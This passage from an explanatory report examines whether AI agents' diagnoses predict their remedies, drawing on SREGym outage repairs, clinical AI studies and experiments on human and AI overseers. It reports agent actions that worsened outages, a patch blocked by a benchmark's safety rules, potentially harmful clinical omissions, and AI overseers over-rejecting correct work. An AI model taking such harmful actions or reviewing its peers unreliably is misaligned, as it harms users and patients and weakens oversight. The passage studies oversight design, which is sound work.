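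On the real data, the controller blocked Gemma 4's mapping of the diagnosis column in one study, which made all 157 of that study's rows unusable for the analysis. When the researchers bypassed the controller, the mapping matched the labels in use on every row. The controller followed the rules, since the evidence on file was incomplete, but blocking the mapping prevented no error in this case.

### Errors, missing rules and lost detail

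Strictly tying the remedy to the diagnosis gives up the repairs that succeed despite a wrong diagnosis. In the SREGym runs, Claude Code diagnosed the fault correctly 72.6 percent of the time and repaired it 75.6 percent of the time. If a perfect rule had chosen every repair from the diagnosis, and every wrong diagnosis had led to a failed repair, the repair rate would have fallen to 72.6 percent. The rules that builders actually write would probably lower it further.

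That calculation leaves out the overseer. In a strict system, a person who corrects the diagnosis also corrects the remedy. If someone corrected even one in eight of the wrong diagnoses, and those corrections had no effect on the free system, the strict system would overtake it. Strict binding therefore makes most sense where someone reviews the diagnosis before the system acts. Without that review, the builder gives up the model's ability to recover from a wrong diagnosis and gains little beyond a clearer record.

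Rules can also be wrong. In the Decision2Care evaluation, the scoring rules counted antibiotics as indicated for every patient with diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel. The researchers kept this rule from an earlier benchmark so that results would be comparable, but note that a surgical guideline allows selected patients with mild cases to go without antibiotics. A controller that ordered treatment by the same rule would overtreat those patients every time, even though its records would be consistent.

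An incomplete rule is harder to notice because the record doesn't show what the rule omits. In the brain-imaging workflow, the code that read the files checked whether the rows of patient data lined up with the rows of images, but none of the scores for labels or output format included the result. When the researchers shuffled half the rows in one study, a classifier trained on the data lost 81 percent of its advantage over chance, even though every column label could still have been correct.

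Lost detail is the most common drawback, and the easiest to reduce. Alongside the diagnosis, the second stage should receive separate, named constraints for facts that bear only on the remedy, such as an allergy, a spending limit or a ban on restarts during business hours. Decision2Care's checks receive the allergy list and kidney function this way. The second stage then has the facts it needs without the whole case file, and an overseer can see and edit each one. For prod-api, the second stage might receive "import too big for the server, 65 percent", "memory at 94 percent" and "no restarts while payments are running".

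Someone will still leave out a constraint that matters, so the second stage, or a separate checker that can read the case file, should be able to block the remedy and explain why, but not substitute another. For example, if the checker finds a payment run that nobody listed, it sends the case back, and the missing constraint goes into the record before the system chooses again.

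## How much a correct diagnosis says about the remedy

Suppose an overseer could always tell whether a diagnosis was right, and stopped the system whenever it was wrong. No real reviewer is that accurate, so the number of failures this overseer would prevent is an upper limit on what blocking on the diagnosis alone could achieve. SREGym scores the diagnosis and the repair separately in every run, which gives enough data to estimate that number.

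### Blocking every wrong diagnosis

In their May 2026 paper, Clark and colleagues tested four pairings of an agent with a model. Each pairing attempted all 90 problems three times, for 270 runs. Without added distractions, the repair worked in 68 to 89 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one.

Claude Code, which diagnosed the fault correctly in 72.6 percent of its runs, repaired the system in 83.6 percent of those and in 54.1 percent of the rest. In numbers of runs, that leaves three groups in which something went wrong:

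- Right diagnosis, failed repair: 270 × 0.726 × (1 − 0.836) = 32 runs.
- Wrong diagnosis, working repair: 270 × 0.274 × 0.541 = 40 runs.
- Wrong diagnosis, failed repair: 270 × 0.274 × (1 − 0.541) = 34 runs.

The repair therefore failed in 66 runs, about 24.5 percent of the total. The perfect overseer would have stopped 34 of those failures and approved the other 32, because their diagnoses were right. It would also have blocked 40 runs in which Claude Code fixed the system despite a wrong diagnosis.

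Repeating the calculation for all four pairings shows how much the trade-off varies. The last column gives the number of working repairs lost per failure stopped.

| Agent and model | Failures stopped | Failures let through | Working repairs lost | Repairs lost per failure stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 18 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 34 | 32 | 40 | 1.2 |
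| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53 | 45 | 28 | 0.5 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 126 | 35 | 35 | 0.3 |

Let G be what a working repair gains compared with handing the incident to an engineer, and L what a failed repair loses by the same comparison. For Claude Code, blocking repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis is worthwhile if 34 × L is greater than 40 × G, so L has to be at least about 1.2 times G. A failed restart that wastes ten minutes probably doesn't meet that threshold, but a failed repair that deletes customer records easily does. For Stratus with Kimi K2.5, blocking is worthwhile even if L is only a third of G. The better an agent recovers from its own wrong diagnoses, the less an overseer gains by blocking the repairs that follow them.

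Correcting the diagnosis would be better than blocking. If the overseer gave Claude Code the right cause in all 74 misdiagnosed runs, and Claude Code then repaired them at its usual rate after a correct diagnosis, about 62 would succeed instead of 40. The overall success rate would rise from 75.6 to about 84 percent. That estimate is probably optimistic, since a fault that is hard to identify is often hard to fix too.

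These figures are approximate, mainly because agents revise their diagnosis as they work. SREGym records the diagnosis an agent submits before starting the repair and never reveals whether it was right. An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis may still find the real cause ten minutes later, unless an overseer ends the run at submission. An overseer who instead sent the case back for more investigation would lose fewer of the 40 repairs.

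The grading also counts some partly correct but incomplete diagnoses as wrong. An AI judge answers nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what kind of fault it is and how far its effects reach, and a diagnosis needs seven favourable answers to pass. The judge agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses, but at a similar error rate it would misclassify about 13 of the 270 runs.

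### Repairs that work despite a wrong diagnosis

Clark and colleagues describe two ways agents fixed faults they had misdiagnosed. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to an action that usually clears it. For example, the command that restarts services made up 35 percent of Claude Code's changes, and a restart can help with many faults whatever the agent believes about them. In other runs, the agent saw that the problem persisted, formed a new theory and tried again.

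Stratus can undo a repair and try another, and its record shows how much repeated attempts matter. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 1.9 attempts and 17 inspections of the system during the repair after a correct diagnosis, compared with 3.8 attempts and 66 inspections after a wrong one. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, Stratus often ran out of time. It then averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those runs fell from 62 to 44 percent.

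Claude Code showed the opposite pattern under the same disturbances. Its diagnostic accuracy fell from 72.6 to 62.6 percent, but its repairs worked about as often as before (75.6 and 76.3 percent). Anyone monitoring only its diagnoses would have concluded that the agent had become much worse at its job.

A wrong diagnosis can still lead an agent to repair the wrong component. In one problem, a shop's web front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus blamed another component's low memory limit, and raising that limit did not fix the fault. Success rates were 25 to 46 percentage points higher after correct diagnoses than after wrong ones, which the researchers take as evidence that a diagnosis helps guide the repair. It probably does, but some of the difference must come from easy problems that the agents could both diagnose and fix.

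The link between a correct diagnosis and a working repair looks less dependable when Claude Code's undisturbed runs are split by type of problem. On the 77 problems that were copied from earlier benchmarks or resembled them, its repairs worked in 85 percent of runs after a right diagnosis and 44 percent after a wrong one. On the 13 problems with kinds of failure new to SREGym, they worked at about the same rate after a right diagnosis (11 of 15 runs) as after a wrong one (18 of 24). The numbers are small, but those 13 problems accounted for nearly half of the 40 repairs that a perfect overseer would have blocked.

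Some of the new problems are *metastable failures*, in which a brief disturbance starts a slowdown that sustains itself. In one, a hotel reservation service gives up on any request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief strain on the service's processors makes requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the strain has passed. Agents reliably found the faulty application setting in problems of this kind, but never explained how it interacted with the limit on the system's capacity. In some runs they corrected the setting and restarted the services, which cleared the backlog and restored the system. An overseer who rejected this fix because the diagnosis was incomplete would have kept the service down longer.

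### Right diagnoses that lead to no repair

An overseer who checked only diagnoses would miss the 32 runs in which Claude Code identified the cause but failed to fix it. This kind of failure becomes much more common when an agent must handle several faults at once with little time for each. The benchmark *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) put agents in charge of a live application for about 90 minutes while roughly 60 faults arrived. About six faults were active at a time. Each lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, and the agent got a turn every two minutes.

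The researchers scored whether the agent located each fault, by naming the service and the faulty component or setting, and whether it repaired the fault before the benchmark did. They tested ten methods, nine of them with two models. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three applications. The last column compares the disruption to users with the disruption in a run where nobody intervened, so a figure above 100 means the agent made matters worse.

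| Method | Model | Located | Repaired | Disruption to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent (rules group the alerts, a model plans) | Kimi K2.5 | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92 |
| RAG (a model groups the alerts and plans) | Kimi K2.5 | 39.8% | 0% | 151 |
| Runbook (fixed rules only) | none | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0% | 0% | 81 |

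The most successful method repaired only 2.4 percent of the faults, and it used no language model. RAG located two in five faults but repaired none, and it left users considerably worse off than if it had done nothing. Small differences in the last column mean little, because a method that never attempted a repair scored 93 with one model and 99 with the other. RAG's increase of half is hard to dismiss as chance, although RAG did better with GPT-5.6 Luna.

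Agents failed at different points between the diagnosis and the repair. Keep-agent, using Kimi K2.5, located 34 percent of all faults without ever acting on the faulty service. A simple agent called ReAct acted 46 times, and 44 of those actions targeted faults it never repaired. Most methods that acted usually chose the right service but applied a remedy that did not work.

Tian and colleagues compare two runs with the same fault, a deployment that pointed to a bad software image. The remedy was to roll back to the previous version. Keep-agent identified the cause and rolled the service back within about three minutes, and the service recovered. Claude Code also identified the affected service, but it made two configuration changes that had no effect and then proposed a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back only two minutes before the fault was due to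 end, too late for the repair to count. A reviewer could have approved Claude Code's diagnosis, and the repair would still have failed.

The time limit explains much of the very low repair rates. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed open until the end, ReAct repaired 50 percent of the faults and located only 20 percent. With ten faults, it repaired 18 percent and located 28 percent. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so they do not isolate the effect of load. The scoring also accepts a location only if it matches the recorded answer exactly, so ReAct may have correctly described some of the faults it repaired but did not "locate". Both models were chosen partly for their low price, and a stronger model might repair more. Still, the order of the two scores reversed when the agent had more time, so neither score can substitute for the other.

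### Diagnostic and management reasoning

Physicians who study clinical reasoning treat choosing a remedy as a separate skill from diagnosis. *Management reasoning* (Cook, Sherbino and Durning, 2018), a short commentary, sets out five differences between diagnosing a patient and managing one. It covers decisions about treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources.

*Management Reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2019) explains why skill in either diagnosis or management doesn't guarantee skill in the other. Diagnosis is mainly classification, and an expert can usually say whether the label is correct. Management means negotiating a plan and adjusting it as the patient responds, and there are usually several reasonable plans. A patient's preferences, the cost of a drug or the distance to the hospital shouldn't influence the diagnosis, but they nearly always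 affect the treatment.

The prod-api outage has the same structure. The diagnosis, "The import has outgrown the server", is either true or false. Moving to a larger server, changing the import to read the file in pieces, and restarting to keep things running until morning could all be reasonable responses. The choice depends on the budget, who is awake to change the code, and whether payments are running, none of which is part of the diagnosis.

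*Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) analysed ten staged videos of outpatient visits to study how doctors plan treatment. It identified six components in the mental outline a doctor follows, including the diagnosis, the available options, the patient's preferences and constraints, and what the patient needs to learn. In some videos, the doctor settled on a treatment too early even though the diagnosis was not in doubt. One chose hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, by reflex for a patient with newly diagnosed hypertension. An overseer who checked the diagnosis, and even whether the drug matched it, would have missed the problem. Because there were only ten videos and all were staged, they cannot show how often this happens.

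Medical training gives management reasoning less attention than diagnosis. *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education* notes that most help for trainees who struggle with clinical reasoning focuses on diagnosis. Evaluations of AI have also favored diagnosis, partly because it is easier to mark.

When researchers score both diagnosis and remedy, the results can be fairly close. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. The models averaged 66.6 percent for diagnosis and 58.8 percent for treatment recommendations. These averages do not show whether the poor recommendations followed right or wrong diagnoses, but the study suggests that some models may have gathered enough information for a diagnosis and too little to choose a treatment. Models could request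 more information in each of three rounds. They obtained about 57 percent of the available test results in the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, which dealt with long-term treatment. Several made one or two requests and then answered without looking at genetic results or at how the patient had responded to earlier treatment.

AI systems can do well at managing disease when they are designed for it. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's research system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. Both consulted by text chat with actors playing patients in 100 scenarios of three visits each, and both could look up clinical guidelines. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its overall plan appropriate in 95 percent of first visits, against 72 percent for the physicians,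 and its treatments precise enough in 96 percent, against 62 percent.

AMIE has a separate component for management, which retrieves guidelines and writes a structured plan that cites them. Earlier versions might have told a patient with a bacterial infection to take "an antibiotic", whereas this one names the drug, dose and duration. The comparison favours a system built around guidelines, since the researchers based the scenarios on guidelines too, and real patients complicate matters more than actors do. Drug knowledge also remained a weak point, even though AMIE and the physicians could presumably have diagnosed many of the patients who take the drugs they were asked about. On a separate set of difficult questions about medicines, AMIE answered 58 percent correctly with reference material to hand, and the physicians 48 percent.

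### Harmful decisions before a right diagnosis

Hospital patients need decisions every day, many of them before anyone is sure of the diagnosis. The accuracy of the final diagnosis is weak evidence of whether those decisions were safe. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined such decisions one by one in 300 cases. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 to a US hospital (from the MIMIC-IV database), and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT.

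The researchers replayed each case in stages. At every stage, the AI system saw the test results available by then, but none of the doctors' opinions, and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay in hospital. At the last stage it also gave a final diagnosis. An AI judge rated every decision for potential harm, from none to severe. AI judges are poor at assessing clinical harm, so the researchers based their main results on human ratings of 300 complete runs. Three people with clinical backgrounds rated each decision, and senior physicians settled the serious disagreements. The AI judge rated decisions unsafe about twice as often as the humans did.

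On the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2 percent of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm (95 percent confidence interval about 43 to 67 percent). The figure was 76.2 percent for MIMIC-IV and 39.6 percent for ASCENT.

Part of that variation arises because a run with more decisions has more chances to include a bad one. The cases averaged 2.7 stages in ASCENT, 4.8 in the Chinese hospital and 5.8 in MIMIC-IV, the same order as the results. The mix of AI systems also differed, because data rules prevented the use of the commercial models on MIMIC-IV. The rate per decision is easier to compare with other work. In the Chinese hospital's cases, 23 percent of decisions at admission had moderate or severe potential for harm, and 29 percent did at the last stage before discharge, although the systems had far more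 evidence by then.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest diagnostician, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 percent of its runs on those cases, but 35.2 percent of these correctly diagnosed runs included a potentially harmful decision. Choosing a system by its diagnoses could mean choosing the more dangerous one. Gemma-3-27B got the final diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct runs were more likely to include a potentially harmful decision.

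The study counted only decisions made before the final diagnosis, when the system may have had a different working diagnosis or none, so these results do not show that a right diagnosis led to a wrong treatment. A system that withholds a heart drug on Monday because its working diagnosis is pneumonia, then diagnoses a heart attack on Wednesday, would count as reaching the right diagnosis by an unsafe route. Its mistake on Monday was a wrong diagnosis, which an overseer might have caught by reviewing it that day. Telling such cases apart from true failures of management would require comparing each harmful decision with the system's working diagnosis at the time.

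How large the problem looks also depends on who judges the harm. Ten clinically trained raters who assessed the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also knew each patient's eventual diagnosis, which can make an earlier oversight look more obvious than it was, although the AI judge's instructions warned against this.

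The most common failure was not taking an urgent action, at 42.0 percent, followed by settling on an answer too early, at 15.0 percent. Omissions are difficult to catch by comparing a remedy with a diagnosis, because everything the system proposed may fit the diagnosis. If the record lists a heart attack as the diagnosis and a scan and bed rest as the remedy, a reviewer without medical training has no reason to ask about the missing drug that prevents clots. Checking for omissions requires a list of what each diagnosis normally calls for and how soon, like the lists of required details in the billing system. In a separate experiment in the paper, corrective feedback that stated the right action and the reason for it resolved most first errors.

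Such a list should also include what the patient doesn't need. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with physicians on whether patients could look after themselves, should see a clinician or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The study did not score diagnoses, and choosing whom to send to a clinic is different from treating someone already in hospital. But a checklist that covers only missing care would push such a system further towards ordering too much.

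## What human and AI reviewers catch when the diagnosis is stated

A pharmacist who reads "hydralazine, for itching" can tell that the drug and the reason don't match. Hospitals have recorded reasons for prescriptions long enough to give some idea of how often checking the drug against the reason catches a mistake, and how reliable the recorded reasons are.

### Alerts for a missing reason

From 2006 to 2012, software at the University of Illinois hospital and its clinics compared orders for certain drugs with the patient's problem list, the record of known conditions. If no condition on the list called for the drug, the software showed an alert with one or more possible diagnoses. The prescriber could add a diagnosis to the list, ignore the alert or cancel the order.

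Suppose a doctor wants metoclopramide for nausea but mistakenly picks metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, from the menu. The patient has no blood pressure problem on record, so an alert suggests "hypertension" as the diagnosis. The software has no information about what the doctor intended, but the suggestion gives a doctor who is thinking about nausea a reason to recheck the drug name.

In *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014) analysed 127,458 of these alerts. They counted an alert as catching an error only if the prescriber abandoned the order and ordered a similarly named drug for the same patient within five minutes. Two clinicians also had to find independently that the chart gave no plausible reason for the first drug. By this definition, the alerts caught 176 errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts.

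In 100 of the 176, the prescriber had chosen the wrong form of the drug fluticasone instead of the nasal spray. Excluding those alerts, the rate falls to about 0.6 per 1,000. The rate also varied widely between drugs. Nitroprusside set off only 19 alerts, but six of them stopped a mix-up with nitroglycerin.

The clearest drawback is the interruption, since prescribers saw about 720 alerts for each error caught. Wrong-drug errors are rare, at roughly one or more per 1,000 prescriptions, so having so few catches per alert doesn't mean that the alerts missed most errors. Nobody knows how many errors prescribers clicked past. There was also no comparison group, so some prescribers might have noticed the mistake without an alert.

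Starting from the diagnosis had a much larger effect in the prototype that Garabedian and colleagues tested. Each of the 32 prescribers handled four invented cases with the prototype and four with their usual commercial system. Pharmacists who did not know which system had produced an order judged 7 of 128 prototype orders wrong (5.5 percent), compared with 38 of 128 from the commercial systems (29.7 percent). The prototype was also faster, taking 1.8 minutes per case, compared with 3.4 and 2.9 for the two commercial systems.

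The prototype's better results can't be attributed to the stated reason alone. Once a prescriber had entered the diagnosis, the prototype also suggested drugs and filled in the dose and frequency, and many of the errors in the other systems were wrong doses, wrong durations or missing parts of a combination. Mix-ups between similar drug names, which a stated reason should most directly expose, were too rare to compare (one order against three). The experiment supports using the diagnosis to generate the options, which goes well beyond writing it down for a reviewer.

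### More appropriate orders, less accurate reasons

*Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of prescribing software that prompts for the reason for an order. Orders became more appropriate in six of the eight studies that measured this. Errors fell in both studies that measured them, but one was the prototype test, and the other involved ready-made orders for meningitis that also supplied the dose.

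One of the reviewed studies looked directly at the work of a single pharmacist. After prescribers began typing the diagnosis into a notes field, the share of prescriptions with a problem the pharmacy had to resolve fell from 3.9 to 1 percent. The prescriptions may have improved, or the diagnosis may have answered questions that would otherwise have needed a phone call. The study had no control group.

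A stated reason can fit the drug without being true of the patient. In one study, prescribers either chose a reason for an antibiotic from a list or typed their own. The reason was appropriate for the drug in 94.5 percent of orders that used the list and 74.6 percent of those with typed text. But the odds that the reason was true of the patient were a quarter as high when it came from the list. A reviewer who checked only whether the reason fit the drug would have rated the list orders higher, even though their reasons were less accurate.

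Another study found that accuracy fell with each extra reason available to choose from. Some prescribers typed nonsense into the reason box to get past the hospital's antibiotic approval system. Junior doctors often copy out orders without knowing what the drugs are for, so the reasons they enter may be guesses. In two studies, orders with unsuitable reasons became less common while total use of the drugs stayed the same, which would happen if prescribers changed the reason but still ordered the drug.

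Asking for a justification that colleagues might read seems to have more effect. Feather and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) that tested three ways of reducing unnecessary antibiotics: software suggested alternatives, doctors had to write a justification for the antibiotic, or doctors saw how their prescribing compared with their peers'. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in these groups and by 11 points in the control group, so the methods themselves account for only about 5 to 7 points. Written justification and peer comparison worked better than suggested alternatives, although participating doctors later said they preferred the suggestions.

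The trial shows that having to give a reason can change what a person does before any reviewer reads it. The same effect isn't guaranteed in an AI system, which doesn't face embarrassment in front of colleagues. The record on accuracy offers a more useful lesson for AI systems, which is that an overseer still has to check the diagnosis against the case file.

### Clinicians who see a wrong AI diagnosis

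*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where a clinician abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Both happen outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues' audit of hospital decisions cites a study of an AI advice system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical record.

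*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation helps clinicians resist bad advice or makes the advice more persuasive. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was wrong.

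| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right | Accuracy gained over working alone | Radiologist matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their comparison with the ranked list supports this, but their comparison with a bare diagnosis does not. Radiologists who saw the reasoning matched a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were more accurate at least partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept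 only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Each format also contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not always for the same patients.

The result for the ranked list is a reason to worry about showing an overseer several candidate diagnoses. The researchers suggest that five named options give a false impression of completeness, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. Adding an entry for "other" and evidence against each candidate might weaken that impression, but the experiment didn't test either. Asking the overseer to write down a diagnosis before seeing the system's list would at least preserve an independent opinion to compare with it. But the list may then help the overseer less. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice improved accuracy when it came before physicians had formed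 a hypothesis and did little afterwards.

Explanations that only point to part of the evidence seem to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone and 87.7 percent with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that most influenced the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5 percent, not a significant further gain.

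A builder can test whether overseers use the diagnosis by swapping in diagnoses from other cases without warning them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a similar test, in which clinicians were shown ten cases with the reasons for the AI's insulin doses shuffled and were not warned. If approval rates stay the same after the diagnoses are swapped, the overseers are approving the remedy without checking the diagnosis.

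Greengrass argues that fluency is no evidence that an explanation is correct, and adopts three properties from earlier work for handling AI output that may be wrong. A clinician should be able to detect an error and correct it without great effort, and should be protected from its consequences if nobody notices it. A stated diagnosis helps mainly with detection. The other two properties depend on what the system does while it waits for the overseer and whether it follows an edit.

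### Physicians who sign off an AI's notes

Google built g-AMIE, an experimental version of its medical system AMIE, around a required physician sign-off. The system interviews the patient by text but may not give them a diagnosis or suggest treatment, and a second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before it goes out. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a message to the patient and writes a note for the physician. The note has four parts: what the patient reported, the measurable findings, an assessment containing the diagnosis, and a plan containing the remedy. The physician can read the whole conversation, edit any part of the note, and then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

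*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

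g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians. An AI judge did this scoring. Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 40 percent less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the list more often when a person had taken the history, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other group. Part of the difference must be that g-AMIE's lists left less to improve.

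Reviewers also tended to shorten g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting the justification for the diagnosis. They may have read the justification first and decided the patient's record didn't need it. But the next person to open the record would see a diagnosis without evidence, and would have to go back to the conversation to check it. A system that depends on later review should keep the original diagnosis and its evidence in a log that edits don't change.

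In one case, reviewers caught that g-AMIE had overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, reviewers consistently corrected false statements of fact, which they could do because the conversation was on the same screen. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in 50 percent of scenarios and the assessment in 36.7 percent. Edits to the plan commonly added an urgent test or a higher level of care.

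These results may understate what reviewers contribute. The researchers suspect that the usual standards for judging notes don't suit notes written by AI, in which case the raters may have marked down sensible cuts. The reviewers also couldn't question the patient themselves, and they reported that the work took considerable effort. No group reviewed a plan without a diagnosis, so the study can't show how much the stated diagnosis helped. Its design does give a physician the chance to catch an unnoticed error before it reaches the patient. The physicians approved 93.3 percent of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits.

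Google's researchers later tried AMIE with real patients at a clinic in Boston, where it did present possible diagnoses to them directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation live, ready to act on any safety concern. This lets a physician react before a patient acts on a wrong diagnosis, but it occupies the physician for the whole conversation, which the sign-off design exists largely to avoid.

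### AI overseers and detailed accounts of the work

A second AI system can review far more cases than a physician can, but it helps only if it gets different cases wrong from the system it reviews. Suppose each system misjudges 20 cases in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 4 cases, but if they misjudge the same 20, the reviewer will catch none of the mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this overlap as what decides whether to use a model as a clinician's second reader, and it matters at least as much when both readers are models. In the SREGym disk problem, two different agents blamed the application in every run, so neither would have been much use as the other's reviewer.

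An overseer also has to leave correct work alone. *Signal detection theory*, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well an overseer can tell wrong work from right work (its *sensitivity*, written d′) from how readily it rejects anything at all (its *decision criterion*, c). Let H be the share of wrong diagnoses it rejects, and F the share of right diagnoses it rejects, known as false alarms. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then

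d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means the overseer leans towards rejecting. In the table, two invented overseers each review 100 wrong and 100 right diagnoses of server outages.

| Overseer | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Suspicious | 98 | 50 | 2.1 | −1.0 | 74% |

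The suspicious overseer catches 14 more errors because it rejects at a lower level of doubt, not because it is better at telling correct cases from incorrect ones. Replacing it with a more capable model would be the wrong response if changing its instructions could restore the earlier threshold.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a detailed account of the work makes AI overseers more likely to accept errors. Its 19 tasks are built from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends either Le Sel, which qualifies, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The overseer sees the recommendation and the reviews, always including the one that exposes the error, and must accept or reject the recommendation.

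The researchers varied the *procedural trace*, the assistant's account of the steps it claims to have taken. Each overseer judged every recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, with a walk through each requirement, and with a longer version in which the assistant also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the wrong restaurant fails. Half the time, labels showed which restaurant each review described. Five models made 4,551 usable judgements.

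Overseers rejected at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace detail, and 98 percent of those rejections named the right problem. But without labels, the average share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39 percent with no trace to 60 percent with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent while d′ stayed roughly level, so the loss came from a shift in their criterion toward rejection.

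The table gives the false-alarm rate with no trace, followed by the rate with the longest trace.

| Overseer | Reviews without labels | Reviews with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | Little change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | Little change |

Without labels, the overseer objected in about 60 percent of false alarms that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. With labels, that objection disappeared. In around half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed. A longer trace contains more claims that such an overseer can find unproven. Confidence scores would not have helped filter out the mistakes of the worst overseer, Qwen3-Next, which reported an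 average confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected and 94.9 when it correctly accepted.

Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed error does than a false alarm. In 1,000 items, half of them wrong, adding a detailed trace would prevent about 7 misses and cause about 105 more false alarms, so a miss would have to do about 15 times as much harm. A missed error in a case of bacterial meningitis easily meets that standard, but one about a routine restart probably doesn't when each false alarm means an unnecessary query to an engineer at 3:47 a.m.

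The finding about gullibility covers only cases where the evidence against each wrong recommendation was on the page. The overseers never had to discover that something was missing, as an overseer of the disk problem would. The experiment also had no human reviewers and used restaurant choices, which are much simpler than diagnoses. Within those limits, it gives a builder good reason to send an AI overseer the diagnosis and its labelled evidence, but not the account of how carefully the first system worked. For prod-api, that means attaching "job started 01:30" to the import hypothesis, so the overseer doesn't have to guess which cause that evidence supports. The builder should also give the overseer a set of diagnoses known to be correct and count how many it rejects.

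### What happens after an overseer objects

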